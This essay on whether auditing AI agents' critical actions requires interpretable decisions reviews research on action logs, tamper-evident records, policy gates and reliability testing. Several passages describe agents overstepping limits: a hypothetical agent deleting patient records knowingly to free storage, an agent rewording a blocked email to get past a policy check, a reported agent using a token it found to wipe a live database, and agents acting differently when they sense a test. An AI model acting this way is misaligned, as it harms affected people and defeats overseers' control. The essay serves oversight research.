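# Interpretable Decisions in AI Agents and the Human Audit of Critical Actions

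## Agents, critical actions and the questions an audit must answer

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps: it calls tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about a database, an agent with the right permissions can change or delete the database. Companies now give agents such permissions mostly in software engineering, and less often in customer service, sales and finance. Since some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, companies ask people to approve them beforehand or examine them afterwards. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, are among those who argue that nobody can hold an agent to account without some understanding of how it reached its decisions. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the auditor wants to find out.

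### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text. On its own, the model takes in text and produces text. Engineers surround it with ordinary software, called the harness, which carries out the model's requests and returns the results. A tool is anything the harness can run for the model, such as a search, a payment, a command on a computer or a message to another agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent simply as an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

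The agent works in a loop. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. Its model starts with its instructions and the news that a part has fallen below the reserve level. It reasons about what to do and calls a tool that requests quotes from suppliers. The harness adds the suppliers' replies to the model's input. The model reads the longer input, picks a supplier and sends the price to the procurement manager for approval. The manager's answer, which may come two days later, also becomes part of the input. The model then places the order and tracks it for about three weeks, until the goods arrive.

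Memory and sub-agents complicate this and make agents harder to inspect from outside. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next except what the harness includes in its input, so agents on long tasks keep a memory, a store of notes that the harness saves and later retrieves. An agent may also split its job among sub-agents, each running its own loop. Zhu and colleagues point out that current tools rarely show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored, and that when sub-agents are involved, finding out who decided on an action means reconstructing nested calls.

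One run of the loop produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states, actions and observations:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, o_1, s_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, s_T)$$

The state $s_t$ is everything the model has in front of it at step $t$: instructions, earlier messages and results, and whatever the harness has loaded from memory. The action $a_t$ is what the model produces from that state, meaning its written reasoning together with the tool call that follows. The observation $o_{t+1}$ is what comes back from the tool. The harness then builds the next state out of all three:

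$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $u$ is the harness's rule for updating the text.

The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same state can lead to different actions on different runs. The agent's state, $s_t$, differs from the state of the world because the agent knows the world only through its observations. For example, a disk can hold something valuable that appears in none of those observations.

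Errors can also carry over from one step to later ones. Zhu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent misperceives something at step $t$, reasons from that mistake at $t+2$, picks the wrong tool as a result at $t+4$ and visibly fails at $t+7$. Someone who examines only the last step will find an action that made sense given the agent's state at that point.

### How long agents run

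The length of an agent's task can be measured in several ways, which give very different answers. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, uses the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a given rate, usually half the time. In February 2026 Anthropic cited a METR estimate of nearly five hours for its model Claude Opus 4.5, at a 50% success rate. That figure is probably out of date. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), described the abilities of public models that bear on AI research as growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The rate at which horizons grow is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon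 trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

No one would want an agent that deletes things to succeed only half the time. Of the research tasks inside OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). People at the company still set the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

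Most stretches of unsupervised work were much shorter in clock time, at least early in the year. Anthropic timed how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A stock-ordering agent like Prakash's may run for weeks and spend nearly all of that time waiting. The number of steps probably matters more to an auditor than any of these durations, since each step is another place the explanation might lie.

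### Which actions are critical

An agent's action is critical when its harm would be severe, hard to reverse, or borne by people who did not agree to it. All three come in degrees, and they apply to the harm rather than the act. Nobody can unsend an email, for example, but a misspelled meeting reminder does no harm worth reversing. The time between when someone could notice the action and when the harm sets in also matters, because that is when someone can intervene. A deletion that takes effect after a thirty-day grace period is much less worrying than one that takes effect at once, even if the two commands look alike.

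Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and had its own model, Claude, group them and score their risk from 1 to 10. Some of the groups make good test cases. In one, agents moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories (average risk 4.8). This action is critical on every count, because sodium reacts violently with water and the people in the room, who bear the harm, have only seconds to respond. In another, agents retrieved patients' medical records and displayed them to whoever asked (4.4). This action is also critical, because if an agent shows a record to the wrong person, nobody can undo the disclosure, and the patient never accepted the risk.

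Deploying a bug fix to a live web application (3.6) is harder to classify. If the fix breaks the site, engineers can usually restore the previous version in minutes, with little loss to customers. But if the fix writes wrong balances into customers' accounts, restoring the old code doesn't correct them. Whether the deployment was critical depends on what the code affects, which an auditor can't determine from the deployment command alone.

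Anthropic found that 0.8% of the sampled calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of how common critical actions are, but I would not read it as a count of them, and it is not obvious whether it is too high or too low.

The figure includes harmless acts such as routine emails to customers. However, Claude could judge a call only from the instructions and conversation around it, and Anthropic could not link calls into whole sessions. Claude could therefore mistake a permanent deletion for a reversible one if that context did not mention that the data had no backup.

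### Before, during and after the act

People can control an agent at three points. In approval, a person accepts or rejects a proposed action before the agent takes it. In monitoring, a person or another model follows the agent's work as it happens and can interrupt it. In an audit, someone other than the agent examines afterwards whether an action was authorised, well founded and likely to recur.

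As users gain experience, they appear to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise, and argues against rules that would require a human to approve every action. That reading is plausible, though Anthropic concedes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Among its business customers, humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none.

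The drift is a problem for critical actions because interruption works only when there is time for it. If the harm follows at once, only approval or a technical block can prevent it, and an audit can at best help to repair the damage, settle who was responsible and prevent a repeat. Approval is also limited, because the approver must judge the action before anyone has seen its results. Zhu and colleagues also warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human overseer takes the blame for an error that arose in the system.

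### Interpretability, explanation and transparency

Writers on AI use "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats them as the same thing, while Zhu and colleagues separate them. The separation is useful for audits. Interpretability is the degree to which a human can understand what caused a system's decision. An explanation is an account of the decision that somebody gives to a person, and it may not match the cause. A bank clerk who tells a customer that "the computer flagged your income" has given an explanation, even if income had nothing to do with the decision.

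Transparency is how much of a system and its records the operator lets others see. A company could publish all the billions of numbers that make up its model without helping readers understand why the model did anything. It could also keep the model secret and still give an auditor enough test results to work out the cause of one decision.

An agent's chain of thought, the text the model writes as it reasons before it answers or acts, is a candidate explanation for its decisions. It also helps the model do the work, since the model can write down an intermediate result and build on it. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that without any chain of thought, models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take people roughly three minutes. The gap between three minutes and the nearly five hours that METR estimated for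 Claude Opus 4.5 overstates the effect of the chain of thought, because the models and tasks differ and METR's agents also have tools. Still, it suggests that much of the reasoning behind a long task has to pass through written text at some point. An auditor can read that text, but it may not give the model's real reasons.

### A deleted volume and four questions

Suppose a company that runs software for medical clinics puts an agent in charge of its cloud storage, with instructions to keep costs down and remove what is no longer in use. One night the agent lists the company's storage volumes (virtual disks) and finds one that no machine is using and nobody has read for seven months. It writes that the volume appears unused, and deletes it. The volume held the only copy of some patient records from a clinic that had closed, and three weeks later a former patient asks for their file.

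The company's auditor first has to establish which volume disappeared, when and through which tool call, and what information the agent had received by then. If a sub-agent issued the command, the auditor also needs to know what instructions the main agent had given it.

The auditor must next ask whether the action was authorised. Technically it was, because the agent's account had permission to delete volumes. The instructions covered volumes "no longer in use", and reasonable people could disagree about whether an archive that nobody has opened for seven months is in use. But no one at the company would have agreed to destroy the only copy of a medical record. If a manager had clicked "approve", the auditor would want to know what the manager had seen on the screen.

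Then there is the question of why the agent did it. Several stories fit the same deletion:

- The agent took seven months without a read to mean that nobody needed the data, and never checked for another copy.
- A note in its memory, left over from an earlier task, wrongly described the volume as test data.
- It confused two similar names and meant to delete a different volume.
- It noticed signs of patient records and went ahead anyway, because deletion would lower costs.

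The first story calls for a better checking procedure, the second for a correction to the agent's memory and the third for a confirmation step. The third is much more alarming, and the company might reasonably withdraw the agent altogether. The stories also differ in how well founded the decision was. An agent misled by a false note acted sensibly on bad information, but one that ignored the signs of patient records did not act sensibly. Human institutions rely heavily on judgments of this kind. CSET gives the examples of a job candidate suing for discrimination and a soldier before a court-martial. In both cases, everyone assumes there is some way to assess how the decision came about.

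Finally, the auditor needs to know whether the agent would do it again. Since the model samples its actions, one deletion could be a one-in-a-thousand accident or what the agent does nearly every time. The auditor could rerun the agent many times from the state $s_t$ just before the deletion, on a copy of the system, and count how often it deletes the volume. That would give an estimate of $\pi(\text{delete} \mid s_t)$ without any theory of the agent's reasons. But the company will never face exactly that state again. It cares about other volumes, other clinics and perhaps other tasks, such as closing dormant accounts. To choose which of those to test, the auditor needs some idea of why the agent deleted this volume.

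## The argument that audit requires interpretable decisions

People who hold that auditors need interpretable agents seldom write the argument out in full. CSET comes close. From its examples of the job candidate and the soldier, it concludes that machine learning systems in high-stakes settings "must be interpretable by human operators". Zhu and colleagues add that developers have to design interpretability into an agent from the start instead of reaching for diagnostics after a failure. With the intermediate steps added, the argument runs roughly as follows:

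1. Someone must be answerable for every critical action.
2. Nobody can be answerable for an action that nobody can audit.
3. An audit must establish why the agent acted, and not only what it did.
4. Only an interpretable decision process reveals why an agent acted.
5. So interpretability is a precondition for letting an agent take critical actions.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Few people dispute that someone should answer for a critical action. Most critics challenge the claims about reasons and interpretability, and whether those claims are true depends on what "reasons" and "interpretability" mean.

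### Answering for the act

The former patient in the storage example never agreed to give an agent access to the clinic's records, gained nothing from the lower storage bill and can't get the file back. The agent has no money to pay damages and no job to lose. Unless a person or company is held responsible for the deletion, the patient bears the whole loss and nobody has much reason to prevent another.

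Holding someone liable for the harm an agent does doesn't necessarily require examining the agent's reasons. Under strict liability, a tiger's owner pays for the harm it does, whatever provoked it, and a legislature could treat agents the same way. Strict liability would still require a limited audit to establish that the agent, rather than a failing disk, destroyed the records. It also works best where money can make up for the harm, which is doubtful for a lost medical history. And if the storage company, the model's developer and the maker of the agent's memory software all contributed to the deletion, they will argue about what went wrong to settle who ultimately pays.

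Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) defend the link between accountability and auditability in *Auditable Agents*. They call a system accountable if an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations, and auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do so. On these definitions, accountability without auditability is close to a contradiction. A company's own admission is a poor substitute for this evidence, because the company may not know what its agent did or may prefer to leave things out.

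### Whether an audit needs the reason

The same paper contains the best case against the next step, from audit to reasons. Nian and colleagues ask what a defensible audit has to deliver, and answer with a verdict in five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is the context in which it occurred, $\nu$ is the finding on whether it complied with a stated policy or violated it, $r$ is the component or chain of components responsible, and $\sigma$ is the guarantee that nobody has tampered with the record. The verdict does not include an explanation of why the agent acted. Nian and colleagues consider requiring interpretability as well, but decide against it because, in their view, a sufficiently detailed record of each action already meets most of that requirement.

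Some rules can clearly be audited without interpreting the model. If an agent must get approval before it deletes a volume, a simple program can compare the approvals with the deletions and report every violation. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a manifesto on building software services out of agents, leaves open whether accountability requires interpretability. It demands a clear causal chain from a person's instruction to the final action, but lists as a research question which records could supply accountability "without requiring full model interpretability".

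Others want the audit record to include the agent's reasons. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a set of design patterns for agent software, requires an audit trail to capture why the agent decided to act as well as what happened. Its sample code shows how hard this is to implement. The code stores the time, the session, the function name and any error message, none of which is a reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log the plans an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. A harness can easily log which information the agent retrieved, but logging software cannot observe whether that information influenced the decision.

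An example from Nian and colleagues raises the same difficulty. An agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the content, and a human approves the second attempt. Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor who sees only the final email can't tell a clean execution from an attempt to get around the policy. That is a good argument for logging the blocked attempt. But even if a complete log shows that the agent reworded the passage that triggered the check, the auditor still has to ask why it did so.

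Asking why an incident happened is useful in practice because different causes need different repairs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back through supervision to the organisation. The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as the tools and information the agent had. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

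An incident usually has several kinds of causes. If a web page contains hidden instructions that trick an agent into leaking private data, the developer can improve how the agent filters its inputs, and the company using the agent can block the page.

Finding the cause of an incident can be hard even for a developer with full access. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis, that several training changes had each looked beneficial but had done harm in combination. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes working out why an incident occurred in its account of AI incident analysis, and describes the field as still at an early stage.

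### One log, three causes

A variation on the storage example shows what an auditor loses without the reason. Suppose the agent's input contained three things besides the list of volumes. The old volume was labeled "retained". A manager, forgetting about archives, had left a note saying that anything unread for six months could be deleted. And the agent's working space was nearly full, under a storage quota that it shared with the old volume. The agent wrote that the volume appeared unused, then deleted it.

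Three different agents could each have produced this exact log. The first misread "retained" as "retired". The second read the label correctly but thought the manager's note overrode it. The third read the label correctly and did not think the note covered archives, but deleted the volume anyway to free its quota.

All three agents received the same state $s_t$ and produced the same action $a_t$. They differ in the model, $\pi$, and in particular in what each would have done in a slightly different state. The table shows the result of changing one thing at a time, assuming for simplicity that each agent behaves the same way on every run.

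| Cause of the deletion | With a clearer label | With a corrected note | With a larger quota | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the label | Spares the volume | Deletes it | Deletes it | Use labels that nobody can confuse, and require a check of retention status |
| Followed the mistaken note | Deletes it | Spares the volume | Deletes it | Correct the note, and look for other deletions it led to |
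| Acted to free its quota | Deletes it | Deletes it | Spares the volume | Withdraw the agent, review its past work and alert the developer |

A company that guesses wrong about why the agent deleted the archive will fix the wrong thing. If it rewrites its labels but the agent did so to free disk space, the next archive will be just as exposed. A larger quota would have prevented this deletion, but it would be a poor remedy, because an agent that destroys records for disk space may do similar things for other gains. The company needs to know what the decision depended on and what tendency that reveals.

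The case also raises a problem for the five-part verdict. A log can show the same chain of responsibility for all three agents, from company to agent to deletion tool. Yet most people would blame a different party for each agent's action: whoever chose the labels, the manager, and either the developer or the person who deployed the agent. If $r$ is supposed to identify who was at fault, and not just whose component ran, an auditor needs to know the agent's reason to fill it in.

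The example has two limits. First, I assumed identical logs, but real ones will often differ somewhere, perhaps because the agent quotes the label it has misread. How often two causes leave the same record is an empirical question. Second, the company could apply every remedy at once. That would be sensible if the remedies did little harm, but withdrawing the agent would mean losing a useful system because of a confusing label.

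### What "interpretable" has to mean

An auditor could fill in that table without looking inside the model. They could edit the label, the note or the quota in a copy of the system, rerun the agent and count the deletions. So it seems that a person can find out why an agent acted even if its workings are unreadable, and that the premise about interpretable decision processes is false.

Whether the claim is false depends on the definition of "interpretable". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used the word for several different things and often left it undefined. On the strictest definition, a model is interpretable if a person could work through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time. Large language models are far from meeting this standard, but long lists of rules and deep decision trees fail it too. A looser definition requires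 each part of the model to have an intuitive meaning. Another requires proof that the training method will reach a particular solution. A fourth allows explanations produced after the fact, which may be useful without describing how the model works.

Under the strictest definition of interpretability, the argument implies that nobody can audit any of today's agents, which is hard to believe given how much an auditor can establish from a simple log. In the causal sense set out earlier, an agent that responds clearly to editing experiments is at least partly interpretable, so the premise is true, but nearly by definition. Lipton concludes that anyone making a claim about interpretability should first define the term. The causal definition suits this argument best because it gives the premise some content without ruling out audits of today's agents. It requires only that an auditor have some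 method, whether reading or experiment, that shows which considerations the decision depended on. Rudin asks for much more in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which calls for developers to use models that people can understand directly.

*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises Maya Krishnan's objection that people want interpretability in order to achieve other aims, such as fairness or reliability, and should pursue those aims by whatever means work. Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. If you ask someone why they gave an answer and they describe their neurons firing, they have given you a cause when you wanted a justification.

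The distinction is useful, but an auditor also needs to know what caused a decision. All three storage agents could offer the same justification, that the volume had been idle for seven months and the note allowed its removal, so an auditor who wanted only a justification would treat them alike. They differ in the cause, which can be stated in terms of labels, notes and quotas rather than neurons. Krishnan is right that an account of the neurons would not help the company much by itself. Zhu and colleagues take a similar position when they propose judging explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, not by how accurately they represent the model's internals. The risk is that a false explanation can be very persuasive. Lipton warns that developers may, deliberately or not, optimise a system to give plausible but misleading accounts, much as admissions officers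 have cited "leadership" to cover for discrimination.

### A strong reading and a weak one

The claim that audit requires interpretable decisions can be read in two ways. The strong reading is that no audit is possible without interpretability. The weak reading is that auditors can audit without it, but cannot answer some of their questions.

The strong reading, that any audit requires interpretable decisions, is false. For any of the three storage agents, an auditor with good records could report when the agent destroyed the only copy of the files, and that it had a valid permission but no one's approval. That is a real audit, and the company could act on it the same day. It establishes what happened and, where the rule is mechanical, whether the action was authorised.

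The weak reading still holds, because some audit questions depend on the agent's reasons. Explaining why the agent acted plainly requires a causal answer, and so does part of predicting whether it would do so again. Reruns from the same state would not settle that prediction, because the three agents would behave differently on other volumes and other tasks. Even whether an action was authorised can depend on the agent's reason when the instructions are vague. An agent that took "no longer in use" to include an untouched archive made a defensible mistake, while the quota-seeking agent broke the same instruction knowingly, if that word applies to it.

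A critic can accept all this and still argue that companies do not need to know why an agent acted. The remaining objections are that companies can test the agent instead, that they never get such answers from people, and that they can make the answer irrelevant.

### Tested reliability

If careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation, as some cases in medicine suggest, perhaps companies should ask for an agent's failure rate instead of its reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out, in the 1970s, how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it works. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the disease returning, until trials found that less drastic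 operations did as well. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* notes that some authors call the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice", since patients may die if hospitals choose a less accurate model that doctors can follow. It answers that clinicians may still prefer interpretable systems. That preference may affect what hospitals buy, but it has little bearing on audits.

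Lipton grants part of the objection. If trusting a model just means being confident that it will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability adds nothing. But accuracy on a test is not enough when the model's actual use differs from the test. Lipton cites a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have given these patients less of it.

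Defenders of testing can fairly reply that the model answered the question its makers had trained it on, and that they should have tested it on the decision they meant to use it for. That works when someone can specify the decision in advance, but an agent with general permissions constantly meets new settings. Grote, who discusses a reliability-based approach in *The Allure of Simplicity*, traces much of the problem with opacity to the question of whether a model's performance will carry over to new settings.

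The numbers are discouraging too. If an agent passes $n$ independent trials without a harmful deletion, the highest failure rate $p$ still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A company would need about three million trials without a failure to show that an agent destroys the only copy of something less than once in a million deletions. It might manage that on simulated systems, but the trials must also resemble the situations the agent will meet, in the right proportions, and a test designer is likely to miss cases like an archive from a defunct clinic. Unlike aspirin, an agent might also behave differently if something in its input suggests a test.

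Even a very low failure rate doesn't help an auditor decide what to do about a failure that has already occurred. Medicine is a better model for audits than the objection suggests, because doctors also investigate the causes of individual reactions. When a patient develops a rash, a doctor may stop the drug, see whether the rash fades, and occasionally give the drug again. The doctor can learn whether the drug caused the rash without knowing the mechanism. An auditor who edits the label and reruns the agent is using the same logic. Reliability testing can show whether a failure will recur in situations like the tested ones, but it doesn't show what caused a particular deletion. Without knowing the cause, the auditor can't judge the risk in situations nobody tested.

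### The double standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, by Zerilli, Knott and others (2019), argues that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People often give reasons that don't match the process behind their decisions. If a human administrator had deleted the volume and said, "I thought it was unused," the company would probably have accepted that without asking for evidence of the mental process behind the decision. Lipton agrees that humans are interpretable only in the sense that they can offer explanations afterwards.

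Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that opaque AI may be as transparent as a person but denies that this settles anything, because the two are opaque in different ways. Hill argues that hidden human processes are stable, similar from person to person and reasonably safe because they evolved slowly in similar environments, whereas AI systems change quickly and come from very different data and goals. An AI could carry out its instructions in a bizarre way, or discriminate in a new way, and still give an ordinary-sounding reason.

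Hill mostly asserts this uniformity rather than measuring it. Some embezzlers pass for honest clerks for years. Language models also learn from human writing, so their mistakes may be more familiar than Hill expects. Still, a manager who has supervised many administrators knows roughly what "I thought it was unused" tends to mean. That experience may not carry over to an agent, or from one version of an agent to the next.

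Another reply, which doesn't depend on how strange AI systems are, is that institutions don't just take a person's word when the stakes are high. A hospital investigating a suspicious deletion would read the administrator's messages, look for a financial motive and ask colleagues about earlier incidents. An equal standard would require comparable evidence about the agent, and some of it is easier to get. For example, investigators could rerun the agent from the moment of decision a thousand times with a different label on the disk, which they can't do with an administrator.

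An everyday explanation of a machine's behavior can also be true but nearly useless. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. One could say that the system "believed" the nose was too high, but to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design let a single sensor trigger the system.

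The double-standard objection succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of a model's workings, since no one has ever had such an account of a person. But an auditor can still ask what caused the act, at the level of detail institutions already expect when a human causes serious harm. The objection also doesn't settle whether the act will recur, because a stated reason helps predict future conduct only when the listener knows how such reasons relate to conduct.

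### Limits in place of explanations

A company might instead arrange matters so that the agent's reasons make no difference. It could take away the permission to delete. It could make every deletion reversible for thirty days. Or it could prove that its software never lets an agent destroy the last copy of anything:

$$\text{for every trajectory and every volume } v: \quad a_t = \text{delete}(v) \text{ takes effect only if another copy of } v \text{ exists.}$$

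If the harness enforces this rule correctly, the rule holds for any model $\pi$. It would have stopped all three storage agents without anyone having to tell them apart.

Controls of this kind are practical. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a gate that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each proposed call against a policy, and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the seconds a model takes to respond. False alarms and delay are therefore weak reasons not to use such a gate. The tests are weaker evidence about mistakes that nobody anticipated, because the testers chose the attacks. The deletion in the storage example was an ordinary call with a valid permission rather than an attack, and a gate without a rule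 about copies would have let it through.

Someone has to think of the rule, and the system has to hold the facts that the rule mentions. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that the relevant records never contain, an auditor can't decide whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. A proof has a similar weakness, because it can guarantee that the inventory lists a copy but not that the inventory is right.

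Making an action reversible helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. The patient asked for the file after three weeks, so a thirty-day grace period would have saved it, but a fourteen-day one would have been too short. Some critical actions, such as showing a medical record to the wrong person, cannot be made reversible.

Suppose, though, that the gate blocks the deletion. The company now knows that its agent tried to destroy the only copy of some patient records, and it has to decide whether to keep using the agent without knowing why it tried. If the agent misread a label, it is fairly safe behind the gate, but if it was trying to free up space, it may find another action that no rule covers. Nian and colleagues don't offer the gate as a replacement for audits, and they value it partly because it produces better evidence for them.

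For narrow jobs, other safeguards can fully replace a causal account of an agent's decisions. If an agent may only move idle volumes to cheaper storage, and anyone can retrieve them, the company hardly needs to know why the agent picked a particular volume. The company needs a causal account more as it hands over decisions that it can't reduce to rules, such as which of a closed clinic's records someone might still want.

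## What action records and feature attribution can show

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted storage belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and wiped the live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, published the agent's command. It named the volume and included a valid token, a string of characters that works like a password. The agent had found the token on the user's machine, and Railway's systems treated the request like any other authenticated command. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the problem began in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, and that the token's broad permissions let the agent reach the live system.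 Railway later recovered the data.

When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it after learning that the deletion was a disaster and might have written much the same thing whatever the cause. The command and the token are better evidence, but they show only what the agent did and what allowed it. A company that plans for an audit can keep much more evidence.

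### What a usable record holds

A good action record lets someone who wasn't there rebuild the state $s_t$ in which the agent acted. In the storage example, the record for the clinic archive would contain roughly the following.

| What to record | In the storage example | What an auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and who gave it | "Remove what is no longer in use", from a named manager | Whether the agent had a mandate to delete anything |
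| Permissions and approvals | An account that may delete any volume, and no approval | Whether anyone agreed to this deletion |
| Model version and settings | The exact model and its standing instructions | Which agent to test or withdraw |
| Context and memory | The list of volumes, their labels and any notes the harness loaded | What the agent could have known |
| Tool calls and results | The listing and its output, then the deletion | Whether the agent looked for another copy |
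| Timestamps from the harness | The listing at 02:10, the deletion at 02:11 | Whether a warning came before the deletion or after it |

Existing logs often lack some of this information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that ran stored agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program had to flag risky kinds of action instead. It flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

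The context is harder to record than the tool calls because it changes during the run. When the model's input grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. Suppose the manager had told the storage agent at the outset to leave archives alone. By the time the agent reached the old volume, that instruction might no longer have been in its input. An auditor who saw only the manager's message and the deletion would conclude that the agent had disobeyed. To find the real fault, they would need to compare the full transcript with what the model received at that step.

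Memory can fail in a similar way. When the harness merges a note that says "on the test server, volumes idle for six months can be deleted" with other notes, it may drop "on the test server". Shah and Kathrotia report that memories lost limits of this kind in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record each time information moves: when the agent reads a tool's result, when the harness summarises or loads a memory, and when the agent acts or delegates. The harness writes the records because the model may misreport what it read. Each record identifies the pieces of information that went in and came out, so an auditor can trace a false note back to its source. Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults. With only a log of tool calls, tracing found the step at fault in 16.7% of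 the faulty runs. This rose to 98.3% with the full records, but only to 48.3% when the records lacked the links between pieces of information. The same people chose the faults and designed the records, so the 98.3% probably won't carry over to faults that nobody anticipated. The finding that the links help is more credible. A thousand records take up about half a megabyte, although the full text they point to takes up more.

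Other proposals call for broader records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for recording the intent behind each call, meaning the task or instruction that connects it to a purpose a human approved. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) starts the record earlier, with the model's fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and deployment. These entries let an auditor see whether two incidents a month apart involved the same model.

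### Protection against tampering

The company that keeps the record may also be the one that owes the patient compensation, so an auditor needs some reason to trust what it hands over. The usual technique is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data, and that changes if anyone alters the data. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

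where $r_i$ is the $i$th record, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two pieces. If someone edits record 40, then $h_{40}$ no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

The chain protects against an agent or outsider who can change only a few entries. An operator who controls the whole store could rewrite record 40 and recompute every later hash, and Shah and Kathrotia say their design does not cover this case. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, distinguishes records that are hard to alter from records whose alteration a third party can detect. For an audit, the company should want the second kind, which it can get by regularly storing the latest hash somewhere outside its control, such as a public log that accepts only additions. The US standards agency NIST lists the integrity of audit trails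 as an open gap for agents, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

None of this ensures that a record is true or complete when the harness first writes it. If the agent acts through a channel that the harness doesn't log, the chain will still verify even though the action is missing from it.

### Explanation packets and logging tiers

A raw log of a long run is too much for most people to read. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose condensing it into a Minimal Explanation Packet, a standard bundle that an agent would issue with each decision. It has six parts:

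- a summary of the plan, including the alternatives the agent rejected
- references to the evidence it retrieved, with hashes
- its tool calls, with inputs, outputs and errors
- any policies it triggered and any disparities between groups of people
- signatures and timestamps
- estimates of the energy and computing it used

Before the decision takes effect, a program checks that the signatures are valid, that the hashes match the stored trace, that the plan agrees with the trace closely enough, and that any disparity between groups is below a limit. If a check fails, the program alerts a human and reverses the decision. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, gives a simpler version with three parts: the explanation, the evidence behind it, and a signal of how reliable it is, such as whether a replay agrees.

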